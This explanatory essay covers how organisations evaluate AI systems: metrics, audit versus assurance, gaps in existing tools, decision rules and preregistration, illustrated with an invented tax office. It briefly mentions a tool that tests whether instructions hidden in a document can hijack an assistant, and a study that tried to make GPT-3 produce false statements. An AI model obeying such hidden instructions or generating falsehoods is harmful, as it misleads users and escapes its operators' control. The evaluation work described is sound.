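# Practical AI evaluation processes and the gaps in existing tools

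## What an AI evaluation process is

An AI evaluation process is the full set of steps an organisation takes to find out whether an AI system is good enough for a particular use. It starts with naming the decision to be made and ends with acting on the findings, with a person responsible for each step. Organisations need this process when they approve or buy a system, while they operate it, and when they consider repairing or withdrawing it. The system may be a product built on a large language model, which generates text in reply to a request, or an older predictive system, such as one that ranks job applicants or scores loan applications.

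The best-known product of AI evaluation is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting such scores, gives a typical example: GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores a nearly perfect 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. A tax office might consider having the same model draft replies to taxpayers' letters, which a clerk would check and send. The head of the office would need to know several things that nobody can work out from the MATH score: whether the drafts get the law and the deadlines right, whether checking a draft takes less time than writing one, whether clerks still read closely after a hundred good drafts in a row, and who is responsible if a bad one goes out.

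*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) lists much the same questions for managers in general: does the tool save staff time or create rework, do employees rely on it until they lose skills, and does it shift liability onto frontline workers? A figure that seems closer to the office's concerns may not help much either. For example, Schwartz and Waters object that an "11% hallucination rate" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact) rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions.

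### Model and system

Part of the problem is that the benchmark tested a model, while the tax office would be using a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms ambiguous in many of them. It offers usable definitions for today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture they fit into. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its Recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, states that models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems.

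In the invented tax office, those further parts would include standing instructions on tone and content, a search function over the tax rules, and the screen on which the clerk reads the draft. Changing any of them can change the letters and what a test measures. For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that a test of memory for events measures the ability to search instead once the system can look the events up on the internet. The paper also argues that results for a bare model will become less and less informative, because they do not represent how the system performs with its tools and instructions.

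It is less settled whether people belong to the system. Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions back to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose 2019 framework allowed the part that carries out a system's output to be human. On that reading, a credit-scoring program and the bank staff who approve the loan form one hybrid system. Sun and colleagues regard this as an ambiguity, and it is one for lawmakers who must assign duties, but evaluators have good reason to count people as part of the system. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) works through the example of a rail operator whose software ranks job applicants. The ranking affects hiring partly by determining which applications staff see first, and a hurried reviewer may default to the top of the list. Measuring the model alone cannot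 reveal that effect. For evaluation, an AI system is therefore a model together with the data, software, instructions, people and workflow through which an organisation uses it.

### Tool and process

An evaluation tool is any single aid to evaluation, such as a benchmark, a checklist, a software package that computes fairness measures, or a template for documenting a dataset. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates tools from frameworks. Frameworks set out principles and high-level strategy, and tools offer concrete steps for putting some part of them into practice. The paper counts some procedures as tools, as well as instruments. A full evaluation process is broader than any of these because it also establishes why the testing is done and what happens afterwards.

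*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes AI evaluation as a chain of steps. People first assess the risks, asking what could go wrong, how severe and likely it would be, and what would be unacceptable. They turn the answers into requirements that specify what must always hold, at which stage of the work, and with what threshold. Evaluators then run the system repeatedly under controlled conditions and record failure rates. The results inform decisions to deploy or block the system, give it more or less autonomy, send its work to human review, or undo a recent change.

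In the hypothetical tax office, the process might begin with a concern that the assistant will draft a reply with the wrong deadline for an appeal. The office sets a maximum acceptable rate of wrong deadlines. Evaluators then have the assistant draft replies to several hundred old letters and measure how often the deadline is wrong, and the head of the office compares that rate with the limit. A testing package can run the test, but the office has to set the limit and have someone who will refuse approval if the drafts exceed it.

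### Construct, measurement, metric and criterion

The deadline example combines several choices that are easier to get right one at a time. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build products on language models, distinguishes four terms.

A construct is the quality one wants to know about, such as accuracy or helpfulness, before choosing a way to measure it. Holmes and colleagues show how constructs can come from the plain questions staff ask. For example, "is this tool creating rework?" leads to productivity, and the worry about shifted liability leads to accountability.

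A measurement turns the construct into something observable, such as a number or an experienced clerk's written opinion of a draft. A metric is a measurement that produces a number by a fixed rule. A criterion is the level on the metric that counts as good enough. In van der Maden and colleagues' example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is the metric, and "F1 above 0.95" is the criterion.

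The F1 score suits tasks in which a system must pick out certain items from many. Suppose that the invented tax office also wants its assistant to find formal objections among incoming letters, so that a specialist can answer them. Out of 1,000 letters, 120 are objections. The assistant flags 100 letters, and 90 of those really are objections. Its precision, the share of flagged letters that are objections, is 90/100 = 0.90. Its recall, the share of objections that it flagged, is 90/120 = 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

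F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

The assistant misses the criterion of 0.95 by a wide margin. Yet another reasonable metric for the same construct is the share of all letters sorted correctly. The assistant overlooked 30 objections and wrongly flagged 10 other letters, so it sorted 960 of 1,000 correctly, or 96%. Had the office written "at least 95% correct" as its criterion, the same assistant with the same errors would have passed. (A program that never flagged anything would reach 88%, with an F1 score of zero.)

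Neither metric determines how many lost objections the office should tolerate. Van der Maden and colleagues observe that thresholds reflect values about what performance is acceptable, so setting one is a separate decision from choosing what to measure and how.

### Outcomes and process, audit and assurance

The figures for the objections are outcome evidence, which concerns what a system does and what results from its use. Process evidence concerns how people designed, built, deployed and oversaw the system, such as whether anyone consulted the clerks, where the example letters came from, and who approves a change to the instructions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls the two "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality. It presents an assurance framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, that covers both.

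Outcome evidence is incomplete because it covers only the cases and conditions that somebody examined. If all the invented office's test letters came from the spring, when most people write about their annual returns, good results would not show how the assistant handles the autumn's penalty disputes, and only a review of how the office collected the letters would reveal the gap. Process evidence is also incomplete, because a team may consult everyone, document everything and still produce an assistant that misstates deadlines. Kim and colleagues rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system later behaves. They do not claim to have shown that good process causes good outcomes, and they say that a proper test would need long studies across several domains.

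Kim and colleagues use this pair of ideas to distinguish audit from assurance, which many people treat as synonyms. They borrow the distinction from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and records for accuracy and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. An AI audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to establish where the system falls short of norms and regulations, and it is somewhat punitive. AI assurance examines both outcomes and process throughout the system's life, and involves working with the people responsible to improve the system. An audit can be one element of assurance.

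This usage is far from universal, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues apply "audit" to examinations of the companies that build the most capable models. These audits cover company practices as well as systems and continue through development and deployment, so they include most of what Kim and colleagues call assurance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use "assurance" to mean how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The UK government complained in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) that people were using "audit" for two different activities. One was compliance review, which grew out of the checking of financial statements, and the other was the bias audit, in which testers submit inputs to a system and observe the outputs. The government's later *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists both as techniques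 within assurance, which fits the scheme of Kim and colleagues. Because usage varies, a buyer who receives an "audit report" should check what the auditors examined and when, rather than infer it from the title.

Neither word specifies who does the work. Strictly, a third party is someone outside both the team and the organisation that build or deploy the system. Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team.

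### Stages and roles

An evaluator examining a process needs to know what the work is and who does it. Kim and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, adapted from Kuehnert and colleagues. The right-hand column below applies these stages to the invented tax office.

| Stage | What people do | Invented tax office |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Decide what problem to solve, and whether AI would improve on present practice | Compare machine drafts with the existing letter templates |
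| Problem formulation | Turn the need into technical choices | Choose between drafting whole replies and suggesting paragraphs |
| Data collection and processing | Gather, label and clean data | Assemble past letters and remove names |
| Modelling | Choose a model and fit it to the task | Select a vendor's language model and write its instructions |
| Testing and validation | Determine whether it performs well enough to deploy | Check drafts against the office's criteria |
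| Deployment | Put the model to work inside a larger process | Add drafts to the clerks' case screen |
| Monitoring | Record how it behaves over time and respond | Track clerks' corrections after the tax rules change |

Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks that the software runs properly and handles varied inputs, from validation, which checks that its performance meets the thresholds for deployment. An assistant can pass testing but fail validation. Real projects often return to earlier stages instead of following them in order, and an organisation that buys a model may have to skip or replace some stages.

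The six roles come largely from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. Leaders set the organisation's goals and policies. Designers turn those goals into a technical problem and plan how people will use the result. Developers prepare data and build the models. Deployers try the system out and fit it into existing work. End-users work with its output. Impacted communities are the people the system affects, directly or indirectly, and those who speak for them. One person may fill several roles. End-users and impacted communities can be different people. In the invented office, the clerks are the end-users, and the taxpayers are an impacted community because they never touch the assistant but miss an appeal if a deadline is wrong.

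### Transparent and actionable

An evaluation that uses sound metrics and involves all six groups can still be of little use to its reader if it is not transparent or its results are not actionable. An evaluation is transparent if the reader can see who did it, what they tested, how they tested it and what limits the work has, and can check it. A result is actionable if it gives a named person grounds for making a particular decision or changing a particular part of the system.

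The statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH is not transparent on its own. Reuel and colleagues trace the figure to accuracy on MATH-500, a single benchmark within the MATH family, as part of a collection called Artificial Analysis. A reader who wanted to check it would also need the wording of the prompts and the model's text-generation settings, and would want to know whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.

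An evaluation can be fully disclosed and still not help anyone decide what to do. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a "results-actionability gap", in which teams collect evaluation data but don't know what to fix because they cannot tell whether a fault lies in the instructions, the search function or the model. The invented tax office could publish every test letter, draft and setting, and conclude that the drafts average 4.1 out of 5 for quality. Anyone could check that figure, but the head of the office would still not know whether to approve the assistant. The head could act on a vendor's one-line advice to use the assistant for changes of address and not for penalties, but would have to take the vendor's word for it.

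## What existing evaluation tools leave out

An organisation like the invented tax office, with a quality score it cannot act on, could easily find more evaluation tools. Researchers, companies, charities and governments have published hundreds. Most are designed for people who build models and cover the middle stages of that work, and most come without evidence that they do what is claimed for them. Two large reviews support this. One sorts tools by user and stage, and the other by the steps of an audit. Both rely mainly on work that predates today's language-model products, so evidence about those products has to come from later, less systematic sources.

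### Who the tools are for

Kuehnert and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus, a database of academic papers, for phrases such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI auditing". They collected the top 100 papers from each database for each phrase and removed duplicates, which left 1,313. They cut this to 416 by discarding papers about particular applications, such as using AI to audit a company's accounts. They then excluded statements of principle, advice too general to follow, and tools too narrow for the review, such as those made for a single organisation. This left 226 tools.

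Only 82 of the 226 tools checked (36.3%) mentioned in their own documentation any test of usability (whether the intended users find the tool easy to use) or effectiveness (whether using it brings the claimed benefit). The paper gives the number of remaining tools as 151, but its percentage for them, 63.7%, corresponds to 144.

The bar for counting as "validated" was low, since a test of the code or a hypothetical case qualified as well as a real-world pilot. Model Cards, a well-known template for describing a trained model, qualified with two hypothetical cases. But a tool that outsiders had tested successfully counted as unvalidated if its documentation didn't mention the test. The 36.3% therefore measures what a prospective user would find when looking at the tool, not the share of tools that work.

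The paper lists the validated tools for each combination of role and stage. The table below counts the entries, with data work and testing each split into two stages. One tool can appear in many cells.

| Role | Value proposition | Problem formulation | Data collection | Data processing | Modelling | Testing | Validation | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
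| Designers | 11 | 20 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 20 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| Developers | 9 | 20 | 37 | 40 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| Deployers | 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| End-users | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Impacted communities | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Of the validated tools, 78.0% address the work of developers, 18.3% that of leaders, 11.0% that of end-users and 9.8% that of impacted communities. The tools cover the modelling stage most often (59.8%) and the value proposition stage least often (17.1%). In the hypothetical tax office, a developer adjusting the assistant could choose among 45 validated tools. Clerks who wanted a say in whether the office should use machine drafts at all would find none, and taxpayers would find one, Microsoft's Community Jury, a procedure for bringing the views of affected people into a project.

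Kuehnert and colleagues add that many of the few tools for end-users and impacted communities are for monitoring, so these people get a voice only after harm may have occurred. Their list only partly supports this, because it has five tools for impacted communities at the problem formulation stage and two at the monitoring stage. The safer conclusion is that these groups have few tools at any stage.

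Developers do most of the technical work and may well need more tools than anyone else, so a crowded cell is not necessarily a sign of waste. Cells with few tools matter because problems can arise there that tools for other stages will miss. AI Fairness 360, a software package from IBM, deals with unfairness in data processing, modelling and testing. Kuehnert and colleagues contrast this with a study of a child-abuse hotline, in which staff made different decisions on the same algorithmic output, so even fair output can lead to unfair treatment. The review names only two validated tools that cover every stage, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist.

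### What auditors lacked

A field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues gave an early sign that individual tools did not amount to a process. Of the 152 audit practitioners surveyed, 62% used existing tools, such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools used or intended for audits and sorted them into seven audit stages. They counted as a tool anything from a statement of principles to software that gathers data from websites. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

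| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems that need scrutiny and the harm they may cause | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Settle what to hold the system to | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine data or models through access the operator provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator's help | 42 |
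| Performance analysis | Measure and explain how the system behaves | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for action on the results | 13 |

The paper also gives a second set of counts, slightly higher for six of the seven stages (194 tools for standards, for instance). Each set adds up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. In both sets, standards and performance analysis have the most tools, and almost no tools help with what comes after the measurements.

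The practitioners had complaints even about the stages with many tools. The 184 tools for standards include 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists, but only six methods for setting standards together with the people affected. Some auditors found such documents too vague to apply, and others found them too narrowly concerned with fairness. They wanted standards that were consistent across audits but also tailored to each system, which is hard to achieve in a single document. Only two of the performance analysis tools were designed specifically for qualitative work, and several auditors doubted whether the popular numerical methods were valid.

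Few tools served other needs. External auditors struggled to obtain data that the operator had not selected for them. Once auditors had the data, they had to interpret it, and one government auditor estimated that working out what the tables and columns meant was 90% of the work. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool made for managing or cleaning audit data, and no public registry of audit reports. Auditors often adapted general-purpose software or wrote their own.

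In *Risky Analysis*, a 2023 review for the US non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon examined the tools that governments use or recommend for AI governance. They called for documentation and quality checks to keep unsuitable methods out of official guidance, and for safeguards against conflicts of interest. Ojewale and colleagues, citing this review, note that official guidance often suggests explainability tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Other researchers have argued that SHAP's values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure was just. A government's recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a tool suits a given purpose.

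The catalogue has its own limits. Ojewale and colleagues searched in English, and 22 of their 27 interviews were with people in North America. They had collected 329 of the 390 tools by October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and stopped collecting in September 2023. Their counts therefore describe tools for predictive systems and online platforms much better than tools for today's assistants and agents.

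### Tools for language models and agents

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an update, although it reviews studies of practitioners and does not count the tools again. The 161 studies it covers, published up to August 2025, show companies adopting toolkits, guidelines and documentation more widely than before. Testing for fairness, which used to depend on the initiative of individual employees, has become routine in some firms. Practitioners still lack tools tailored to their application, their industry and the way their team works. Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran a controlled experiment.

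The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives a rough picture of what developers are publishing now. Of twenty entries uploaded between 12 October and 12 November 2026, thirteen are technical tools and seven are procedural, such as checklists and registers. More than half deal mainly with generative models or agents. One tests whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack an assistant, and another tests whether an AI tutor teaches students differently depending on their background. The subject matter has changed since Ojewale and colleagues made their catalogue, but most entries are still software for measuring behaviour.

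This is a snapshot of one catalogue, and how the OECD compiles it affects the mix of tools. The OECD says most of the technical tools are open-source projects in the top 1% for popularity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. This favours software written for developers. The OECD also says it does not vet the tools it lists.

According to *EvalSense* (2026), toolkits that run language models through standard benchmarks generally don't help users design an evaluation or judge whether a method suits a particular field. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) finds that most open-source evaluation packages report aggregate scores without analysing in detail how the model failed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that the metrics themselves need testing, because their agreement with human judgement varies by domain.

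*LLM-FACETS* (2026) objects that frameworks for checking factual accuracy require programming skills, and that tools that use a cloud-based language model to score outputs send the texts to an outside company. The invented tax office would have to consider both, since its lawyers may not program and its letters contain confidential tax details.

Several of these papers introduce their own toolkits, which creates an incentive to find fault with existing ones. But their criticisms agree with those of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed several years earlier.

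Newer software has begun to fill some of the gaps. *AuditKIT* (2026) presents a library that tests language models and agents. It assesses document retrieval, tool use and task outcomes separately, which could help a team find which part to fix. It also reports when it has too little evidence to give a score. In one of the paper's case studies, changing only how the software extracted answers from the models' responses altered the models' apparent ranking.

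### Five requirements for a better process

Kim and colleagues turn the gaps in existing tools into five requirements for an evaluation process.

Their first requirement is that an evaluation examine both process and outcomes. They draw on Jakob Mökander, who distinguishes audits of a provider's governance from audits of the technology itself. Mökander found that research on both was flourishing but with little dialogue between the two. An organisation may therefore receive separate reports on its procedures and its model, with nothing to connect a failure in one to a cause in the other.

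The second requirement, coverage of every stage and every role, follows from the sparsely filled cells in Kuehnert and colleagues' table. Interviewing more people is not enough to meet it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, found that companies involve stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers and compliance. People consulted for those reasons may have little chance to question whether the system should exist.

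Third, many frameworks lack clear instructions and state aspirations that nobody can carry out as written. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 40 frameworks for *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* and found that many did not name an audience. Those that did usually described it in general terms, which makes the work hard to assign. Kim and colleagues want evaluators to have specific questions for each role and a written description of better and worse practice.

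The fourth requirement is concrete recommendations for improvement. Kim and colleagues cite a lack of standards as the gap here. Costanza-Chock and colleagues had found the standards for evaluating AI systems minimal at best. Later work found some convergence on the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework, but both remain broad. The link to recommendations is indirect, since an evaluator can tell a team how to improve only if somebody has first described better practice. Interviews by van der Maden and colleagues support the requirement more directly. When product teams did not fully trust the available metrics, they kept the few they could act on instead of adding more.

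The last requirement is evidence that the process is usable and effective, because nearly two-thirds of tools offer none. However, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that volunteers for studies of responsible-AI tools may already be motivated to use them, so good results may not carry over to their colleagues.

### Where the list falls short

Kim and colleagues wrote this list to introduce an assurance framework designed to satisfy it, so they had little reason to include requirements that the framework would struggle to meet. Three of the group, Kuehnert, Kim and Hoda Heidari, also wrote the review behind the second and fifth requirements. The work's funders included NIST and a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. Ojewale and colleagues found similar gaps independently, so there is good reason to think they are real.

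Even the listed requirements proved difficult. Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They collected no data on outcomes, such as how well the models performed, and interviewed nobody from the affected communities, so they left half of the first requirement and part of the second untested.

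The five requirements leave out cost, which limits how fully anyone can meet the second. For their two trials, Kim and colleagues interviewed eleven people for one to two hours each, and ideally an assessor would return after every stage. Some of the experts they consulted raised concerns about the time and money involved. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any former employer submitting to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited resources start at the value proposition, where changes are cheapest. That is sensible, but it sacrifices full coverage, and none of the five requirements helps an organisation decide what else to leave out.

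The five requirements don't cover statistical quality either. Suppose the invented tax office will accept wrong deadlines in at most 3% of drafts, and evaluators find them in six of 300 sampled drafts, or 2%. The assistant appears to pass, but with a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.9% to 4.3%, so the rate may well be above the limit. An evaluation could satisfy all five requirements on paper and still report this as a pass. It could also use a metric that doesn't measure what anyone cares about.

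A concrete recommendation may also have no effect if nobody has to act on it. None of the five requirements calls for a named person who must decide, or for a rule fixed in advance about which result leads to which action. The framework itself goes further than the list, with a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage and later visits to check whether the organisation has followed earlier advice. One civil-society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that designing the consequences of an audit should matter as much as designing the audit itself.

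Finally, the list shows gaps in what people have published, which may differ from gaps in what they use. Large companies have internal frameworks that outside reviewers cannot count, and several of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed mentioned them. A published tool may also have no users. The teams that van der Maden and colleagues studied hoped to automate their evaluations but relied heavily on their own intuition, users' feedback and experts' opinions. An empty cell in a table of tools may mean that nobody does that kind of evaluation, or that people do it without a published tool.

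### Common kinds of tool compared

With those reservations, the five requirements help show what an organisation gets from its existing tools. The table below gives a judgement of what five common kinds of tool typically provide, though individual tools can do better or worse. Two of these kinds, risk frameworks and management standards, are easy to confuse. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known risk framework, as voluntary guidance and contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard to which an organisation can be certified. The certificate concerns how the organisation manages AI, so it counts as process evidence.

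In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova observe that documentation templates such as Model Cards, designed to support development inside technology companies, are becoming central to compliance with laws such as the AI Act. A template completed to satisfy a regulator may do little to help a team find faults.

Combining different kinds of tools fills some of the gaps. For example, a benchmark can supply evidence about outcomes that a management standard does not. But whichever tools it combines, the organisation still has to work out for itself which decision the evidence is for.

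| Kind of tool | Process and outcomes | Stages and roles | Clear instructions | Concrete recommendations | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Outcomes, usually of a model alone | Testing; mainly developers | For running the test, but seldom for choosing it | No, only a score | Varies; many have known flaws |
| Testing software | Outcomes | Testing and some monitoring; mainly developers | Yes, for people who can program | Rarely; newer packages help to locate faults | Often tests of the code or worked cases |
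| Documentation templates | Mostly process, with some reported results | Several stages; readers in many roles | Yes, on what to record | No | Often hypothetical cases |
| Risk frameworks | Both in principle | All stages and most roles | Broad; users must choose the tests | General actions | Limited; Kuehnert and colleagues left high-level guidance out of their count |
| Management standards | Mainly the organisation's processes | Whole organisation; mainly leaders and compliance staff | Yes, on what to have in place | Where the organisation falls short of the standard | Certification shows conformity, not better AI systems |

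## Starting from the decision the evaluation must inform

An organisation should identify the decision it faces before it chooses among these tools. It may be deciding whether to build, pilot, adopt, restrict or withdraw a system, and evidence that justifies one of these steps may be useless for another. Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, that many evaluations start with what to measure and never state clearly what the measurement is for.

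A usable statement of the decision names the person who will make it, the date, the options, the present practice and the people who will bear the errors. For the invented tax office, it might look like this:

| Part of the decision | Invented tax office |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the office |
| By when | 30 June, when the vendor's offer expires |
| Options | Adopt the assistant for all letters, restrict it to simple ones, keep testing, or stop |
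| Present practice | Clerks write replies from templates, and 6% of replies contain a material error |
| Who bears the errors | Taxpayers who miss a deadline or pay the wrong amount, and clerks who have to put it right |

A material error here is one that could change what a taxpayer pays, claims or does next.

A decision to "adopt" the assistant is still too vague unless the office says what the assistant may do. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes that organisations decide about a use at a particular scope, which includes the system's authority, how closely people check it, the number of cases, any limit on each transaction, and the population affected. A program that recommends refunds to a clerk and one that pays refunds by itself are the same business idea, but good results from the first do not justify adopting the second.

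Even a change in volume can invalidate a result. In one of Srivastava's scenarios, which use made-up data, 1% of a system's actions are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. At the pilot's 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 with no checks, so the pilot looks safe. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, the loss would be $1.2 million, and the company would have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions to stay within its limit. Its reviewers can read 600 cases a day and recognise 85% of the unsafe ones they read, so they would stop only 31%. Similarly, if the invented tax office later wants to send some drafts without a clerk's check, it will need new evidence for that decision.

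### Choosing the comparator

Suppose 4% of the replies written with the assistant contain a material error. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often clerks make such errors without it. A fair comparison uses the letters that taxpayers receive under each arrangement, because clerks will correct some bad drafts and may overlook others. The same reviewers should judge both sets of letters, using the same definition of a material error. If the office had taken its 6% from complaints, it would have missed every error that nobody complained about, and comparing that figure with a careful review of the new letters would make the assistant look worse than it is.

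It may also make sense to compare the assistant with better templates, which might reduce errors at a fraction of the cost. If the office compares the assistant only with its old templates, it could pay far more than necessary for an improvement.

A comparison of averages also doesn't show which errors are new. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) uses the term "counterfactual miss" for a bad decision that people would not have made without the AI. Its opening example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. A 2023 report found that Cruise's cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars in San Francisco. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged them about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and GM took the cars off the road everywhere.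 Lehner and Yeo think that overall safety rates hardly affected these decisions. But the reaction was not necessarily irrational, because a single accident can reveal a design fault that doesn't show up in averages.

Lehner and Yeo use illustrative numbers to show how such misses can turn a decision-maker against a useful system. In their example, a clinician uses AI to read the scans of 1,000 patients. The AI leads the clinician to find 25 cancers that would otherwise have been missed, and to miss 10 that would otherwise have been found. Judged by these outcomes alone, using the AI raises the clinic's expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible results) from 0.18 to 0.40. But because a missed cancer usually prompts a review and a correct diagnosis does not, Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of the misses due to the AI come to light, bringing heavy blame and lawsuits,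 while only 1% of the extra discoveries do. With these consequences included, the clinic's expected utility falls to 0.15, below the 0.18 it had without the AI, although patients are better off.

The people who decide and the people who benefit can therefore have good reasons to disagree, so the decision statement should record who bears the errors. The example also shows the risk of asking staff to estimate the comparator. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overrate their own unaided accuracy and to believe in hindsight that they would never have made the AI's mistake. The invented office should instead count the errors in a sample of old replies.

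### Writing the rule before seeing the results

The invented office's decision rule is to adopt the assistant if the 95% interval for the new error rate (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the sample) is entirely below 6%, and to stop if the interval is entirely above 6%. Otherwise, the office will keep testing or restrict the assistant's use.

If reviewers find 12 material errors in 300 replies, the observed rate is 4% and the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, so the office keeps testing. If they find 40 in 1,000, the rate is still 4%, but the interval runs from about 3.0% to 5.4%, so the office adopts the system. This rule treats the 6% threshold as exact. If that figure also came from a small sample, the office should calculate the interval for the difference between the two rates.

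The office has to write this down before testing because someone could make almost any result look like a pass afterwards. They could decide that a wrong reference number was not a material error, leave out an awkward batch of letters, or switch metrics. For instance, the assistant that sorted formal objections failed on its F1 score but would have passed on the share of letters sorted correctly. People who already like the system may make such changes in good faith because each one seems reasonable. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which proposes thresholds for approving AI systems, gives the same reason for registering its own test plan in advance: adjusting thresholds after seeing outcomes introduces selection bias.

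The "otherwise" part of the rule needs the most detail. If the office recalculates the interval after every batch and stops as soon as the result is favorable, it will approve bad systems more often than the 95% suggests. Before the test, it should decide how many times it will calculate the interval, the largest sample it will pay for, and which simple letters it might restrict the assistant to. If it picks those letters after the test, it may pick types that went well by luck.

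Preregistration makes such commitments checkable. Evaluators file their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, and readers can later compare the report with it. Most jurisdictions require something similar for clinical trials. Carro and colleagues build preregistration into a protocol of six phases:

1. State the goals, the success criteria, and the resources and constraints.
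2. Choose the evaluation methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and preregister it with the first two phases.
4. Collect the data, after a pilot if necessary.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and examine anything unexpected.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every deviation from the plan and file the final report.

The plan can stay private or go only to selected reviewers, which would suit an office with confidential letters. Evaluators may depart from it if they say so. Reuel and colleagues would also have evaluators record how well they expect the system to do against a baseline, so that nobody can later present a disappointing result as the expected one.

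*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 language models, then registered its datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026 and applied them to six models released afterwards. The researchers could not have tailored the plan to those models' results, because the models did not exist yet. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) registered a plan for five runs of an autonomous research system, excluding an earlier pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, the researchers changed the plan to count the pilot as the first run. The paper discloses when they made this change, so readers can decide how far to discount the pilot.

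Carro and colleagues answer two common objections to preregistration. It requires more work at the start, but that work can reveal that the planned sample is too small while there is still time to enlarge it. Evaluators can still explore, as long as they label the exploration as such. Carro and colleagues concede that the protocol is a poor fit for very urgent evaluations, purely exploratory ones, and routine ones whose methods and criteria are already standard.

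Their evidence that the protocol helps is thin. Five of their six worked examples apply it to studies that others had already completed, and the sixth is hypothetical. In one of the five, researchers had tried to make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements. The reconstructed plan sets a target of more than 70% false statements, and the study had achieved 74%. Nobody can tell whether evaluators would have set the same target before seeing that result.

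The protocol also leaves a gap where the tax office most needs help. Carro and colleagues do not cover in detail how to use results to decide on deployment, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for sorting images but catastrophic for a self-driving car. They add that the protocol is less suited to studies of how AI affects people's performance, such as the office's comparison of clerks with and without the assistant. The office can use the protocol to file its plan, but it has to supply the decision rule and design the comparison itself.

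### Working out what testing is worth

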